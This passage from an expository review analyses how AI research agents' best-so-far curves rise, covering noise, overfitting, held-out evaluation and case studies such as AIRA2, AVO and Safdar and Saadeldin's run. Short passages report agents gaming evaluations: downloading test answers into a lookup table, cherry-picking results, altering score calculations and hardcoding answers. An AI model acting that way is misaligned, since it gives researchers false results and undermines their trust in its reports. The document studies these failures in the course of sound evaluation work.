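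The same shuffle works for the share of the largest step. The analyst keeps the baseline first, shuffles everything else many times, and computes the share for each order. This test is limited because every order ends at the same final best. A candidate far better than all the others produces a dominant step in almost any order, so an ordinary result shows only that the candidate's place in the sequence was ordinary.

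Bug fixes also caused jumps in Li's campaign that had nothing to do with search. Over the full 10,469 experiments, the best score jumped each time somebody fixed one of the four bugs, because the fix raised the scores of all later candidates. A smooth curve can mislead too. Li fitted a power law to the agents' curve and got an R² of 0.93, but the shuffled curves averaged 0.81, because almost any curve that never falls will fit a power law fairly well.

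### Plateaus in simulated evolution

Evolutionary algorithms are not blind in this strict sense, because they keep a population of candidates and copy the better ones more often, although they change the copies at random. In the late 1990s, Erik van Nimwegen, James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell studied why the score in such searches often stays flat for a long time and then rises suddenly, a pattern they called epochal evolution.

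*The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity* illustrates this with a test problem in which only one candidate scores 3, while 3,069 score 2, about 3.14 million score 1, and the rest score 0. These counts fit a puzzle with three blocks, each with 1,024 possible versions of which one is correct. A blind draw would solve the whole puzzle about once in 1.07 billion tries. Evolution needs far fewer tries because it keeps each correct block while the others change.

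During a plateau, members of the population keep changing in ways that leave the score the same. They drift through the huge set of equally good candidates until one of them chances on a rare connection to a higher level, which the paper calls a portal. *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search* explains why the curve stays flat until then. In a population of M candidates, the proportion at a higher level can only change in units of 1/M. When the expected gain per generation is much smaller than that, the proportion usually stays the same for many generations in a row.

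However, a run can have long plateaus without a large share, because the share depends on the size of the steps and not on the wait between them. In the puzzle, each correct block adds one point. A run that solves the three blocks one at a time has three equal steps, so the largest step accounts for 33 percent of the gain, well below the 61 percent that H(k)/k gives for three steps. Readers of the chart will easily confuse long waits with large steps, since a small step after a long wait looks dramatic.

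Simulated populations can also lose a discovery. In *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*, when the route to a higher level passed through lower-scoring candidates, the population often lost a new best candidate, either because it left no copies by chance or because a harmful change spoiled it. The best score in the current population then spikes briefly. A best-so-far curve would count that spike as a permanent step, which is accurate for a research agent that saves its best version but would overstate the progress of a population that doesn't. Zhang and colleagues found in their evolutionary searches that strong language models mostly escape the long plateaus when they write the changes themselves.

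### Bayesian optimization and LEAPBench

Bayesian optimization spends some computation on choosing each try, which pays off when an experiment is expensive. After every result it fits a statistical model to all the scores so far. For each untried candidate x, the model gives a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is small near candidates the search has already tested and large far from them. A common rule, GP-UCB, then picks the candidate with the highest value of

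μ(x) + κ·σ(x),

where κ sets how much the search values uncertainty. With κ = 1, a candidate with a prediction of 65 and an uncertainty of 10 wins over one with 70 and 2. If it then scores 58, the best-so-far curve stays flat, but the model has become more accurate in a region it knew little about. Some flat stretches in these curves are therefore the price of information, whereas in random search a failed try has no effect on the next.

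LEAPBench tests whether language models search better than this. Pareto's *Introducing LEAPBench* describes 55 tasks, of which 45 come from biology, such as designing proteins or adjusting the conditions in a fermentation tank, and ten come from randomized trials in education. Real experiments would be far too slow, so the team trained a regression model for each task on published results. Those results include more than 2,700 data points from over 370 biology studies. The language model proposes a design, and the regression model returns a single score, which the language model sees before proposing another.

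Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the evolutionary searches, compared twelve language models with GP-UCB by the area under the best-so-far curve. They removed the scientific names so that the models and GP-UCB saw the same unlabelled parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, beating GP-UCB on 64 percent of the tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, beat it on 11 percent. No model was ahead on more than half of the tasks by a statistically significant margin.

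Scientific names might have given the language models an advantage, since they were trained on scientific literature, unlike GP-UCB. The names helped on the education tasks but more often hurt on the biology tasks. On six tasks where the most common published choice is not the best, models kept returning to it even when another scored higher.

The team also trained the small Llama model on more than 5,000 recorded searches, with a reward based on the whole curve. The trained model searched more efficiently on 14 of 21 tasks it had not seen in training. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a fair coin would come up heads at least 14 times in 21 tosses about 9 percent of the time.

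LEAPBench was built to measure speed, and its 30 tries are too few to show clearly how concentrated the gains are. Blind search would set only three new bests on average in that many tries, and the largest of three steps averages 61 percent of the total gain. The benchmark also relies on regression models that predict a design's result from past results, so it can't show a real surprise, such as a design that works for a reason nobody has published.

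*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* found a similar result using measured data instead of regression models. Five leading language models were tested on seven datasets, and no setup clearly beat the average statistical method across all seven. The models did beat the best statistical method on two datasets, organic solar cell materials and short self-assembling peptides.

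### Where the chance model fails for agents

The 1/n rule assumes that the agent learns nothing from earlier tries. An agent that edits its best program so far violates this from the start, because its tries are not draws from the original pool. Wergen's review covers a simple case in which the average score rises a little with every try and the spread stays the same. The chance of a new best then settles at a constant level instead of falling towards zero. For one common bell-like distribution, if the average rises by 8 percent of a standard deviation per try, 100 tries produce about eleven new bests, compared with four under blind search.

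Real runs can set far more new bests than blind search would. Karpathy's two-day run kept 20 of 700 changes, while blind search would average about six new bests in 700 tries. One run by Ferreira and colleagues set 24 new bests in 275 tries, compared with about five for blind search. It combined a language model with CMA-ES, an older evolutionary method that learns which combinations of settings tend to score well. The language model proposed about a third of the candidates and produced a quarter of the new bests, so most of the sustained improvement came from CMA-ES.

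H(k)/k is less affected by this failure than the 1/n rule is. Suppose every try starts from the current best, has a one in ten chance of improving it, and adds an exponentially distributed amount when it succeeds. A hundred tries then produce about ten steps rather than four, but the steps are still independent and exponential, so the largest of ten averages 29 percent of the total gain. The formula needs only the number of steps that occurred, whatever process produced them. H(k)/k is therefore the right comparison for the share of an agent's largest step, and H(n) − 1 for the number of steps it made.

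The formula also fails for agents because language models tend to propose candidates close to those they have already seen. In the study of the seven biochemical datasets, models with step-by-step reasoning covered less of the search space than a method that changes one component of the best candidate at random. The models stated an intention to explore in 92 percent of their reasoning records, but that intention did not correlate with how unusual their choices were. A hundred near-copies are equivalent to far fewer than a hundred independent draws. If they cluster around a good candidate, they are likely to produce small steps and unlikely to produce a large one.

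An agent also tends to try its most promising ideas first, as most of the separate agents in *AutoScientists* did when they halved the batch size. Early steps are then larger than later ones, so the largest step's share of the improvement can exceed H(k)/k without any rare discovery.

An agent may not use its results at all. The biochemical study cites a 2025 experiment in which open models did no worse when researchers replaced the true scores with randomly permuted ones. Such an agent's tries are not random draws, because they reflect what the model learned in training, but none of its improvement comes from feedback. The five newer models in the biochemical study instead changed their beliefs more after each result than the evidence justified.

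## How can noise and overfitting distort the curve?

Every score has some measurement error, which the calculations for blind search left out. Training the same script with two different random seeds, which set things like the model's starting weights, gives slightly different results. Testing a model on a different set of sixteen questions also changes its score. A best-so-far curve is especially sensitive to these errors because lucky scores are more likely to set new bests.

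### The luckiest of many scores

Suppose ten candidates are equally good and their scores differ only because of noise, which is independent and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will be 1.5 points too high on average. With 100 candidates, it will be 2.5 points too high. Those 100 candidates will also set about four new bests by chance, so a curve with four steps and a total rise of 2.5 standard deviations may contain no real improvement.

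When the candidates do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula from animal breeding to estimate how much:

real part of the lead = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, and e is the standard deviation of the errors that differ from one candidate to the next. If e equals s, half of the lead is luck, and if e is three times s, nine tenths is.

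In one experiment, small Qwen models, which are open models from Alibaba, rewrote their own instructions in a loop and kept a rewrite if it scored better. The results were also scored on 600 held-out questions that the loops never used. When a loop chose between rewrites on 16 questions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its held-out accuracy. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On one task, the score in the 16-question loops rose by 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it started.

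Variation between random seeds can be just as misleading. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a study of systems that learn to detect faked medical images, the best single result was 87.0, but the same configuration averaged 79.3 over three seeds, no better than a control that learned nothing. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes a self-training method that raised accuracy by 4.0 points with one seed and lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points with two others.

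### False jumps and false climbs

Noise can make the largest step's share of the improvement appear too high or too low. Which error is more likely depends on whether the loop stores the score of its best version or measures that version again each time.

Suppose a research loop keeps its best recorded score and accepts a new candidate only if it scores higher. The baseline is 50, and the noise has a standard deviation of two points. A candidate with a true level of 51 happens to score 55. The agent later finds a real improvement to 53, but this candidate has only about a one in six chance of scoring above 55. If it doesn't, the curve shows a jump of five points and then a plateau, so the largest step's share is 100 percent. With exact scores, the curve would have shown steps of one and two points, and the share would have been 67 percent.

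Hu and Tang call this possibility lock-in. In their 16-question loops, changes accepted against an earlier winner looked 5.2 points better than they were, whereas their model predicts 9.7 points without lock-in. The smaller figure is consistent with lock-in, but they did not isolate the cause.

If a loop re-scores the current best program alongside each candidate, a worthless change wins half the time by chance. After 100 worthless changes, the loop has accepted about 50, each with a positive measured gain. Adding up those gains produces a long, even climb in which the largest step makes up only about 6 percent of the total, though the program is no better than before. If the changes are slightly harmful, the program gets steadily worse while every accepted change still shows a measured gain.

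### Overfitting to the score

Repeating a measurement with a new seed exposes a lucky run, but it may not expose overfitting. A candidate overfits when it fits the test questions that guided the search, so it does well on them every time but worse on new questions.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) shows how overfitting can make a search look almost perfectly successful when it has made no progress on new data. A coding agent looked for a way to choose 32 out of 107 computer tasks so that a model's results on the 32 would predict its score on all 107. The agent had results from six models, and the researchers withheld those from a seventh. Over 34 candidate methods, the prediction error on the six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on the seventh went from 3.90 to 4.00.

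An agent can also overfit after a real discovery. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), an agent searching for a formula to fit some data found that a single sine term explained most of the variation, with an R² of 0.960, and announced a "Breakthrough". A version with a few small corrections reached 0.961 on the development data and 0.593 on hidden data that tested extrapolation. This version generalized best, but the agent moved away from it as it kept optimizing, so the later steps on its development curve lowered its score on the hidden data.

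*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed large collections of automated searches over model settings. It used test data to compare the version each search finally selected with the best version that search had selected earlier. Among searches that had found a noticeable real improvement, about 60 percent lost none of it, while about 10 percent lost all of it or more. Larger datasets reduced these losses, as did averaging the score over several splits of the data.

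Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) provide reassuring evidence about overfitting in research agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They ran Claude-based agents on eight machine-learning tasks, and the validation scores that guided the agents stayed close to the held-out scores throughout. The agents did just as well when the only feedback was whether a model had beaten the previous best. To produce overfitting, the researchers had to give the agents the validation data and tell them to maximize the score "at all costs". In that test, 38 of 102 new bests performed more than 10 percent better on the validation data than on the held-out data.

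These results are compatible with the alarming ones. Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000 examples, whereas Hu and Tang's smallest had 16 questions and the task-selection agent had only six models to fit. Curves are most suspect when they come from small test sets or from agents that can read the answers.

### Redrawing the curve with held-out scores

To redraw a curve, the analyst takes the version the search had selected at each point in the run, which is the one with the best validation score so far, and plots its held-out score. Picking the version with the best held-out score instead would turn the held-out data into another selection set, and luck would again inflate the scores.

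The redrawn curve can fall, which can push the largest step's share above 100 percent. Suppose the held-out scores of successive versions are 50, 58, 55 and 56. The largest step is 8 points, but the net rise is only 6, so the usual formula gives 133 percent. Dividing by the sum of the upward steps instead gives 8 out of 9, or 89 percent. The analyst can report that figure and state the 3-point fall separately.

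Redrawing the curve with held-out scores can also reverse the conclusion about whether a run advanced by one jump or by sustained gains. When Hu and Tang used a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, the first round of rewriting produced 90 to 112 percent of the final gain. They then restarted the loop from one of its own finished instructions, with 16 selection questions. On two tasks, the loop's reported scores rose by a further 12.5 and 14.1 points, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. Nearly all of the real gain came in one early jump, even though the reported scores kept rising.

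### AIRA2's hidden evaluation

An inaccurate score can also send the search in the wrong direction. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AIRA2*, using a research agent from Meta that enters past Kaggle machine learning competitions. Earlier agents typically chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, so a candidate solution could win because its data split was easy or its scoring code had a bug. The team saw bugs that produced perfect validation scores regardless of the data, which no correctly scored solution could then beat.

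Their remedy, Hidden Consistent Evaluation, divides the labelled data once, before the search starts. The agent trains on 80 percent. Another 10 percent is used to compute the score that guides the search, and the last 10 percent is used only to choose the final version. The agent never sees the labels for either of the smaller sets, and a separate program does the scoring.

The team ran AIRA2 on 30 contests for 72 hours each, with three repeats. They measured its percentile rank, which is roughly the percentage of contest entries it beat.

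| | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| With hidden evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The differences are 15.0 and 19.7 points, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. Either way, the shape of the curve changed as well as its height. Without the protocol, the agent gained nothing in the last two days and seemed to have run out of ideas, but the same agent kept improving when it used the protocol.

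Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the stall to noisy evaluation rather than memorization of the data. They found that choosing the final version by its search score worked almost as well as choosing it by its score on the unseen set. If the agent had been fitting the search set closely, the search score should have been the worse guide. However, they changed the splits, the hiding of answers and the scoring all at once, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

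Even a held-out score is unreliable if the agent can access the answers. On a different benchmark, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 of 20 tasks, but a manual audit raised concerns about five of them. In one, the agent had downloaded the test answers and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score.

### AutoResearchExam's paired curves

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* (2026) builds the redrawn curve into a benchmark. Agents work for 24 hours on each of 29 research tasks, without internet access, and may submit as often as they like. They see a validation score after each submission. When that score is a new best, the system also runs a hidden test and never shows the agent the result. Each run therefore produces two curves, and only the hidden-test curve can fall, because the validation curve includes only new bests. In the published example, Claude Fable 5.1 worked on speeding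 up text generation on ordinary processors, and the hidden-test curve dropped at one point while the validation curve kept rising.

The main measure is the area under the hidden curve, divided by the length of the run:

AUARC = (r_1·Δt_1 + ... + r_n·Δt_n) / T

Here r_i is the hidden-test reward of the version that was best on validation during interval i, Δt_i is the length of that interval, and T is the total time. Suppose that in a 24-hour run, a version with a hidden reward of 0.4 replaces the baseline at hour 2, and a version with a hidden reward of 0.3 replaces it at hour 12. The area is (0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 12) / 24, or about 0.32. If the validation rewards were 0.4 and 0.5, the validation area would be about 0.42. Bespoke Labs divides the difference by the larger area, which gives a gap of 24 percent here. It cautions that a gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, and Zou and colleagues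 point out that a test split can be harder than the validation split.

The hidden curves show that late gains are often real. Bespoke Labs reports that about 79 percent of the runs by Muse Spark 1.3, one of the models tested, still improved after the twelfth hour.

An analyst measuring the largest step's share would do better to use the raw scores, because converting them to rewards compresses later gains. Rewards run from 0 for a trivial baseline to 1, with a strong reference solution at about 0.5. If the baseline accuracy is 80 percent and the reference is 90 percent, an agent that reaches 90 percent and then 95 percent earns rewards of 0.5 and 0.67. The first step then accounts for 75 percent of the total gain measured in reward, 67 percent measured in accuracy, and 50 percent measured on a logarithmic scale of errors.

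### Winning back old ground

A run can also show gains that are real but not new. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) asked coding agents to write programs that play games on their own. They saved every version and later replayed more than 5,000 of them on held-out games. The main test was a dungeon game with 80 held-out seeds, each fixing one playthrough. The same program always gets the same result on the same seed, so one can track the result on each seed from version to version.

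Early in a session, between 13 and 90 percent of the seeds that a new version gained, depending on the model, had never been cleared before. By the final third, that share was essentially zero in all 21 combinations of model and settings, so nearly all late gains were seeds that the agent's programs had already cleared and then lost. Suppose the best version so far clears 60 seeds, and its successor loses six of those but regains seven that earlier versions had cleared. The best-so-far curve rises by one, although the agent has cleared no new seeds.

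Huang and Xiao also used the replays to test a common worry, that agents throw away their best version and ship a worse one. When they picked the best version on half of the seeds and scored it on the other half, the typical session lost 0.01 on the study's scale, which combines success and speed. Picking and scoring on the same seeds had given a loss of 0.05, most of which was the winner's curse. Some of the loss was real, since in 36 of 100 sessions an earlier version was still better by at least 0.02.

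### Remedies

Repeating runs comes first, because every later check depends on how large the noise is. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, had an agent tune a small neural network that steers a spacecraft. They trained the unchanged baseline with several seeds and used the standard deviation of its scores, σ, as the unit for every later claim. Averaging runs also reduces the noise, so the mean of four runs has half the error of a single run.

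The next step is to set a significance margin, the minimum gain a candidate must show before it counts. With no margin, the agent in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) kept 47 of 100 iterations, and that number alone doesn't show how many were lucky. A margin of 2σ is common but too small for a long search scored on single runs, because about two in a group of 100 worthless candidates would pass it by luck. With a margin of 3.3σ, there would be a 5 percent chance that any of the 100 passed.

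Strict margins inside the loop can reduce real gains. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) compared acceptance rules over 30 runs. The simple rule of keeping the best-scoring candidate produced an average real gain of 7.04 points, while a strict margin that allowed for the number of comparisons produced only 2.35. The paper's own method gained 7.02 points with far fewer accepted changes. In three of the runs it accepted three or four, while the simple rule accepted 9 to 14. When there are fewer steps, the largest one must account for a higher minimum share of the improvement, so the acceptance rule alone can make equal progress look more concentrated. Hu and Tang also found that none of their stricter rules beat simple acceptance over whole runs. It may therefore be better to let the agent search without a strict margin and apply one afterwards, when judging the curve.

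To confirm the result, Jain and Linares then re-ran the top few configurations on seeds not used in the search, and reported the new average instead of the original best score. They accepted a gain only if this average beat the baseline's by at least 2σ. On one task, steering a spacecraft to meet another, the gain was about 15σ, far more than luck would explain.

Even a small number of fresh questions can make the reported gain more accurate. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 questions the search had not used, at a tenth of the search's cost, and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Fresh evidence during a run might also improve the run's final result. Huang and Xiao split sessions into two branches and gave one of them new validation seeds. With Claude Fable 5, the branch with new seeds did better in all nine completed pairs, by an average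 of 12.4 percentage points, but tests with two other models showed no clear effect.

To measure the steps that led to the final version, the analyst has to re-score every accepted version, not just the last, on the same fresh seeds after the search ends. For a run like Karpathy's, with 20 accepted changes and five-minute experiments, running five seeds for each version and the baseline would take about nine hours on one processor, much less than the two days the search took. The new scores form a held-out curve, which the analyst can use to compute the largest step's share of the improvement.

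The last check is to remove each change in turn from the final version and measure the loss. Jain and Linares keep an edit if removing it worsens the score by at least σ, and mark it as a candidate for deletion if the score moves by less than half of σ. In the rendezvous run, five of the agent's nine edits met the threshold for keeping. Removing any one of the other four made no clear difference, but removing all four together made the result worse, so all nine stayed. The effects of single removals therefore need not add up to the total gain, and an analyst who attributes the gain to individual changes should also test the apparently useless ones as a group.

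## In which runs did one step make most of the gain?

The clearest case is the ten-week run by Safdar and Saadeldin, in which the first change the agent kept produced 79.5 percent of the gain in CIFAR-10 accuracy. Other well-documented runs also contain large steps, but their shares of the total gain are smaller or less certain.

### A missing standard part

Safdar and Saadeldin divide the total gain of 26.92 points as follows. The last column leaves out the first change and shows each row's share of the remaining 5.51 points.

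| Change | Gain (points) | Share of total | Share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward layer in each block | 21.41 | 79.5% | – |
| Training recipe (learning rate, warm-up, augmentation) | 2.58 | 9.6% | 47% |
| Convolutional shortcut | 0.81 | 3.0% | 15% |
| Extra training signals at intermediate layers | 0.74 | 2.7% | 13% |
| Other small changes | 0.47 | 1.8% | 9% |
| Position encoding | 0.26 | 1.0% | 5% |
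| Layer scaling and a fix to the shortcut | 0.26 | 1.0% | 5% |
| Four stages instead of three | 0.15 | 0.6% | 3% |
| Gated activation function | 0.12 | 0.4% | 2% |
| Learned attention temperature | 0.12 | 0.4% | 2% |

The training recipe's row combines about nine kept changes, so the shortcut was the largest single step after the first. If the gain were split at random among 22 steps, the largest would average about 17 percent, slightly more than the shortcut's 15 percent. The run therefore looks ordinary once the first change is set aside.

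The largest step was the agent's first experiment, which changed a single setting to turn on a feedforward layer. This is a small network that processes features after an attention layer has mixed information between them. Nearly every transformer has one, but the starting code had it switched off.

A later experiment suggests that the step was large mainly because it came first. In its thirty-ninth experiment, the agent tried a deeper network without the feedforward layers, which scored 94.03 percent, only 1.07 points below the best version at that time. Adding the feedforward layer had raised the weak baseline's score by 21.41 points, but by the later experiment, extra depth and a better training recipe apparently made up for most of that gain when it was left out.

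Splitting the run into its phases leads to the same conclusion. After the first phase, the human supervisors let the agent search research papers and encouraged it to change the code as well as the settings. They later moved it to CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, and then to ImageNet, a much larger one.

| Phase | Kept changes | Gain (points) | Largest step's share | Average share by chance |
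|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 of 42 (36%) | 25.43 | 84% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10, with research papers | 8 of 21 (38%) | 1.49 | 40% | 34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 of 31 (32%) | 2.03 | 38% | 29% |
| ImageNet | 2 of 17 (12%) | 0.26 | 54% | 75% |

Only the first phase has a step far larger than chance would produce, and the large gains in that phase ended early. The agent kept four of its first six changes, which added 5.71 points each on average, but only six of its last 29, which added 0.17 points each on average.

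Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the long run of small steps mainly to their greedy rule for keeping changes, which also stops the agent from returning to an earlier branch or combining two ideas that failed separately. They attribute a smaller part to the agent itself. After a bold idea failed, it proposed only cautious changes for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. In the ImageNet phase, it followed its last success with five variations on the same idea, all of which failed. In its notes from that stretch, the agent called for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation.

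This explanation plausibly accounts for the plateaus but not for the big first step, which happened under the same rule. The simpler reason for the difference is that the baseline had one obvious gap, which the agent filled immediately. Safdar and Saadeldin warn that the concentration of the gain may be specific to this problem. They ran one agent once, did not repeat every kept change with several seeds, and had no human researcher attempt the same task.

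A search can also start from a weak baseline on purpose. Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, used a language model to evolve programs that help a planner find an optimal sequence of actions to a goal. Each program chooses which facts about a problem the planner should track together when estimating the distance to the goal. The starting program simply tracked every goal separately. The model rewrote it over 100 rounds in each of seven planning domains, and in four of them the final program matched or beat the best of five comparison methods.

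The scoring in that study could make steps even larger. The system tested each program on 129 problems in order of difficulty, stopped at the first failure, and gave the remaining problems a default score. If a program first fails on the 30th problem, and a single edit moves its first failure to the 90th, it earns credit for 60 more problems in one step. The size of that step depends on how the test treats failure as well as on how good the edit was.

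### A new way to pose the problem

An agent can also make a large gain by reformulating its task. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, three days each on two scientific problems, without human help. Neither is a leading model any longer. The problems were to predict the state of an electricity grid with 2,000 connection points and to forecast the carbon in forests over 40 years.

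| Problem | Agent | Change in error | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity grid | Claude | −88% | A different network, made larger and trained for longer |
| Electricity grid | Codex | −99.5% | A network combined with a classical equation solver |
| Forest carbon | Claude | −12% on validation data, −8.8% on held-out data | Training the network on its own forecasts |
| Forest carbon | Codex | −37% on validation data, +25% on held-out data | Blending the forecasts of many models |

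In the most successful run, Codex spent about a day on network designs and training objectives. Then, instead of treating the network's prediction as the final answer, it used it as the first guess for Newton–Raphson, a classical method that corrects a guess repeatedly until the grid's equations balance. The standard solver runs 50 corrections, while Codex's version ran between zero and four, depending on how far the guess was from balancing the equations. By the end of the run, the error had fallen from 1.157 to 0.006.

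The 99.5 percent reduction in error covers the whole run, and the reformulation's share of it depends on the scale. If the first day's work had already brought the error down to 0.139, where Claude's run on the same problem ended, the reformulation would account for only 12 percent of the reduction on a linear scale but 60 percent on a logarithmic one. The logarithmic figure is more informative here, since an error of 0.006 is 23 times smaller than one of 0.139. Codex's method was more accurate but slower, taking about 54 milliseconds per case when it processed many cases together, compared with 3.3 for Claude's network.

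The other three runs got much less from their extra time. On the grid problem, Claude did most of its useful exploring in the first 12 hours and spent the remaining 60 tuning learning rates. On the forest problem, it found one real improvement in three days, so its largest step accounted for 100 percent of the gain, which was small.

Codex made no progress on the forest problem for nearly 40 hours. It then trained 80 to 100 models and blended their forecasts in about 277 stages. This lowered the validation error but left the held-out error worse than the baseline. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. However, their results list the validation score for the blend and the held-out score for a single model, so part of the gap may come from that difference.

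A shorter run of 12 hours did better on the same forest data. Claude replaced a network that forecasts one year after another with a group of networks that forecast all the years at once, which cut the held-out error by 35 percent. Neither three-day run produced that idea.

#### How often the idea turns up

The three-day runs extend a larger study of 20 scientific benchmarks, from astronomy to genomics. In the main experiments, each agent started from the best published model and had 12 hours and eight graphics processors. On every benchmark, at least one of the four agents beat the published model. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average improvement, 10.4 percent, and Codex had the lowest, 4.4 percent.

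Two of the 20 benchmarks account for 53 percent of Opus's average improvement, and its median improvement is only 5.6 percent. These figures measure how concentrated the gains are across tasks rather than within a run. Most of the improvements came from familiar engineering, such as better learning-rate schedules and larger models.

Zhong and colleagues then repeated Opus's runs on six benchmarks, which helps to separate rare ideas from large gains that any competent run would find. The two benchmarks with the largest gains behaved very differently:

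| Benchmark | Improvement in four runs | Improvement from tuning settings alone |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity grid (smaller version) | 64%, 65%, 33%, 29% | 4.6% |
| Images of Mars | 46%, 45%, 48%, 44% | 4.3% |

On the grid benchmark, the agent thought to add the physical error that the test measures to the network's training objective in only two of the four runs. Those two runs gained about twice as much as the others, so the idea probably accounted for around half of their improvement. On the Mars images, most of the gain came from switching to a stronger image model. The agent did this in every run, so a forecaster could expect it in the next one too.

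Cheating can also produce a large step. Before the main experiments, Zhong and colleagues tried 12 tasks in which an agent worked directly with the original research code and data. In five of them, the agent cheated severely by reporting only favourable parts of the test, using test data to choose its model, changing how the score was calculated, or writing the answers into its program. In the main study, the agents could not see the test data, and a separate agent scored their models. A third agent checked the record of each run for misconduct and flagged no runs.

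Better instructions seem to make useful reformulations more common. Zhong and colleagues wrote three short documents for the agents. The first contained instructions to review the literature and try ambitious ideas before safe ones, the second covered how to keep the processors busy, and the third was a reminder to check every hour whether they were only adjusting settings. With these documents, Opus's average improvement rose from 10.4 to 20.1 percent and Codex's from 4.4 to 8.1 percent. On the smaller grid, Opus went from 64 to 91 percent after it made the physical error its main training objective and used the grid's equations to correct the network's outputs.

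Despite these averages, Codex did better with the documents on only 12 of the 20 benchmarks. On the smaller grid, it was 5 percent better than the baseline without them and 13 percent worse with them. Zhong and colleagues wrote the documents after studying how agents failed on these benchmarks, so the benefit may be smaller on others.

### A removed bottleneck

An agent can make a program much faster by removing a bottleneck. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this with an agent that rewrote the attention calculation for an NVIDIA graphics processor. Attention accounts for much of a language model's computation, and engineers had already spent months optimizing it for this chip. Over seven days, the agent explored more than 500 directions and saved 40 versions. The final version was up to 3.5 percent faster than NVIDIA's own library and up to 10.5 percent faster than FlashAttention-4,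 the leading open-source program.

Speed rose in jumps, with plateaus between them. The five largest jumps came at versions 8, 13, 20, 30 and 33, and the NVIDIA team measured the effect of the last three. In causal attention, each word can draw only on itself and earlier words, while in non-causal attention it can draw on all of them.

| Version | Bottleneck | Gain, non-causal | Gain, causal |
|---|---|---|---|
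| 20 | A check in every pass of the main loop forced threads to synchronize | +8.1% | +1.6% |
| 30 | One group of threads sat idle until two multiplications had both finished | +1.1% | +0.4% |
| 33 | The same group had too few registers, the chip's fastest storage | +2.1% | about 0 |

The change in version 20 was the largest of the run. Previously, the program checked whether it needed to rescale its running result and skipped the calculation if it did not. The agent removed the check and had the program always rescale, multiplying by one when no change was needed. This was faster because the check had slowed every pass, while the extra multiplication took almost no time.

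Even so, version 20 accounted for less of its run's gain than the feedforward layer did in Safdar and Saadeldin's. It makes up about 71 percent of the non-causal gain from the three measured jumps, on a logarithmic scale. Its share of the whole run must be lower, because versions 8 and 13 also brought large gains and many smaller refinements added more. The size of the step also depends on the test: the same edit gave five times as much on non-causal attention as on causal attention, where the program still needed the check for part of the work.

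The last two jumps were connected. Version 30 let one group of threads start work earlier, while a multiplication was still running. After that, any delay in that group slowed the whole program, so the group's shortage of registers began to matter. In version 33, the agent gave it eight more registers, taking them from a group that had some to spare.

The plateaus might have lasted longer without the system's supervisor, which detected when the agent was stuck and suggested new directions. When Chen and colleagues removed the supervisor in 24-hour tests on two other programs, the final versions took 88 and 48 percent longer to run. Removing the agent's library of manuals and example code instead increased running time by only 2 and 14 percent. These figures are rough because the team reports one result for each setup, but the supervisor's effect was large on both programs.

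The pin-inserting robots in *ENPIRE* also made much of their progress through a few ideas. Each robot had its own coding agent, and the agents tested different training methods in parallel and copied one another's successes. The regularization idea that added 10.8 percentage points was the 37th of at least 76 ideas. Because the final success rate was near 100 percent, that idea accounted for more than half of the gain only if the starting rate was above about 78 percent.

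That curve shows the average of the team's best success rates, so in a team of eight, a ten-point improvement by one robot raises it by just over one point. The curve rises further as the other agents copy the idea. A jump in the team's curve therefore depends on both how good an idea is and how fast it spreads, and a single robot's curve could be considerably more abrupt.

### Better research tools, and what the large steps have in common

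Some large gains come from improving the way the agent does its research. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a contest entry whose official score rose from 0.1041 to 0.2344 over 47 submissions, taking it from 608th place to 122nd. Most of the large steps followed improvements to the research process, such as the local test used to judge candidates and the software that ran the search, rather than changes to the model itself. This evidence comes from one campaign with human guidance, and nobody has rerun it with the old tools to see how much lower the score would have been.

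In nearly all these runs, the large step removed a specific obstacle: a missing layer, a training objective that ignored the physics, or a check that slowed every pass of a loop. How soon another large step might follow depends on the obstacle. An agent can add a missing layer only once, so Safdar and Saadeldin's first experiment gives little evidence of what their agent would find next. Removing a bottleneck in a program can expose another, as version 30 did in the attention run. Reformulations most resemble the rare insight that believers in single breakthroughs have in mind, but they are also the hardest to rely on. On the one benchmark where Zhong and colleagues repeated a run that depended on such an idea, the same agent, given the same amount of time, missed the idea in half of its attempts.

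## Which runs kept improving, and did they end higher?

Language models that often improve on their previous best tend to finish with better results. The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' study of evolutionary search, in which every model started from the same solutions and had the same number of tries. Research agents have also kept improving for days or weeks on harder problems, but their gains usually shrank over time, and the longest run depended on daily messages from a person.

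### Frequent small gains and the final score

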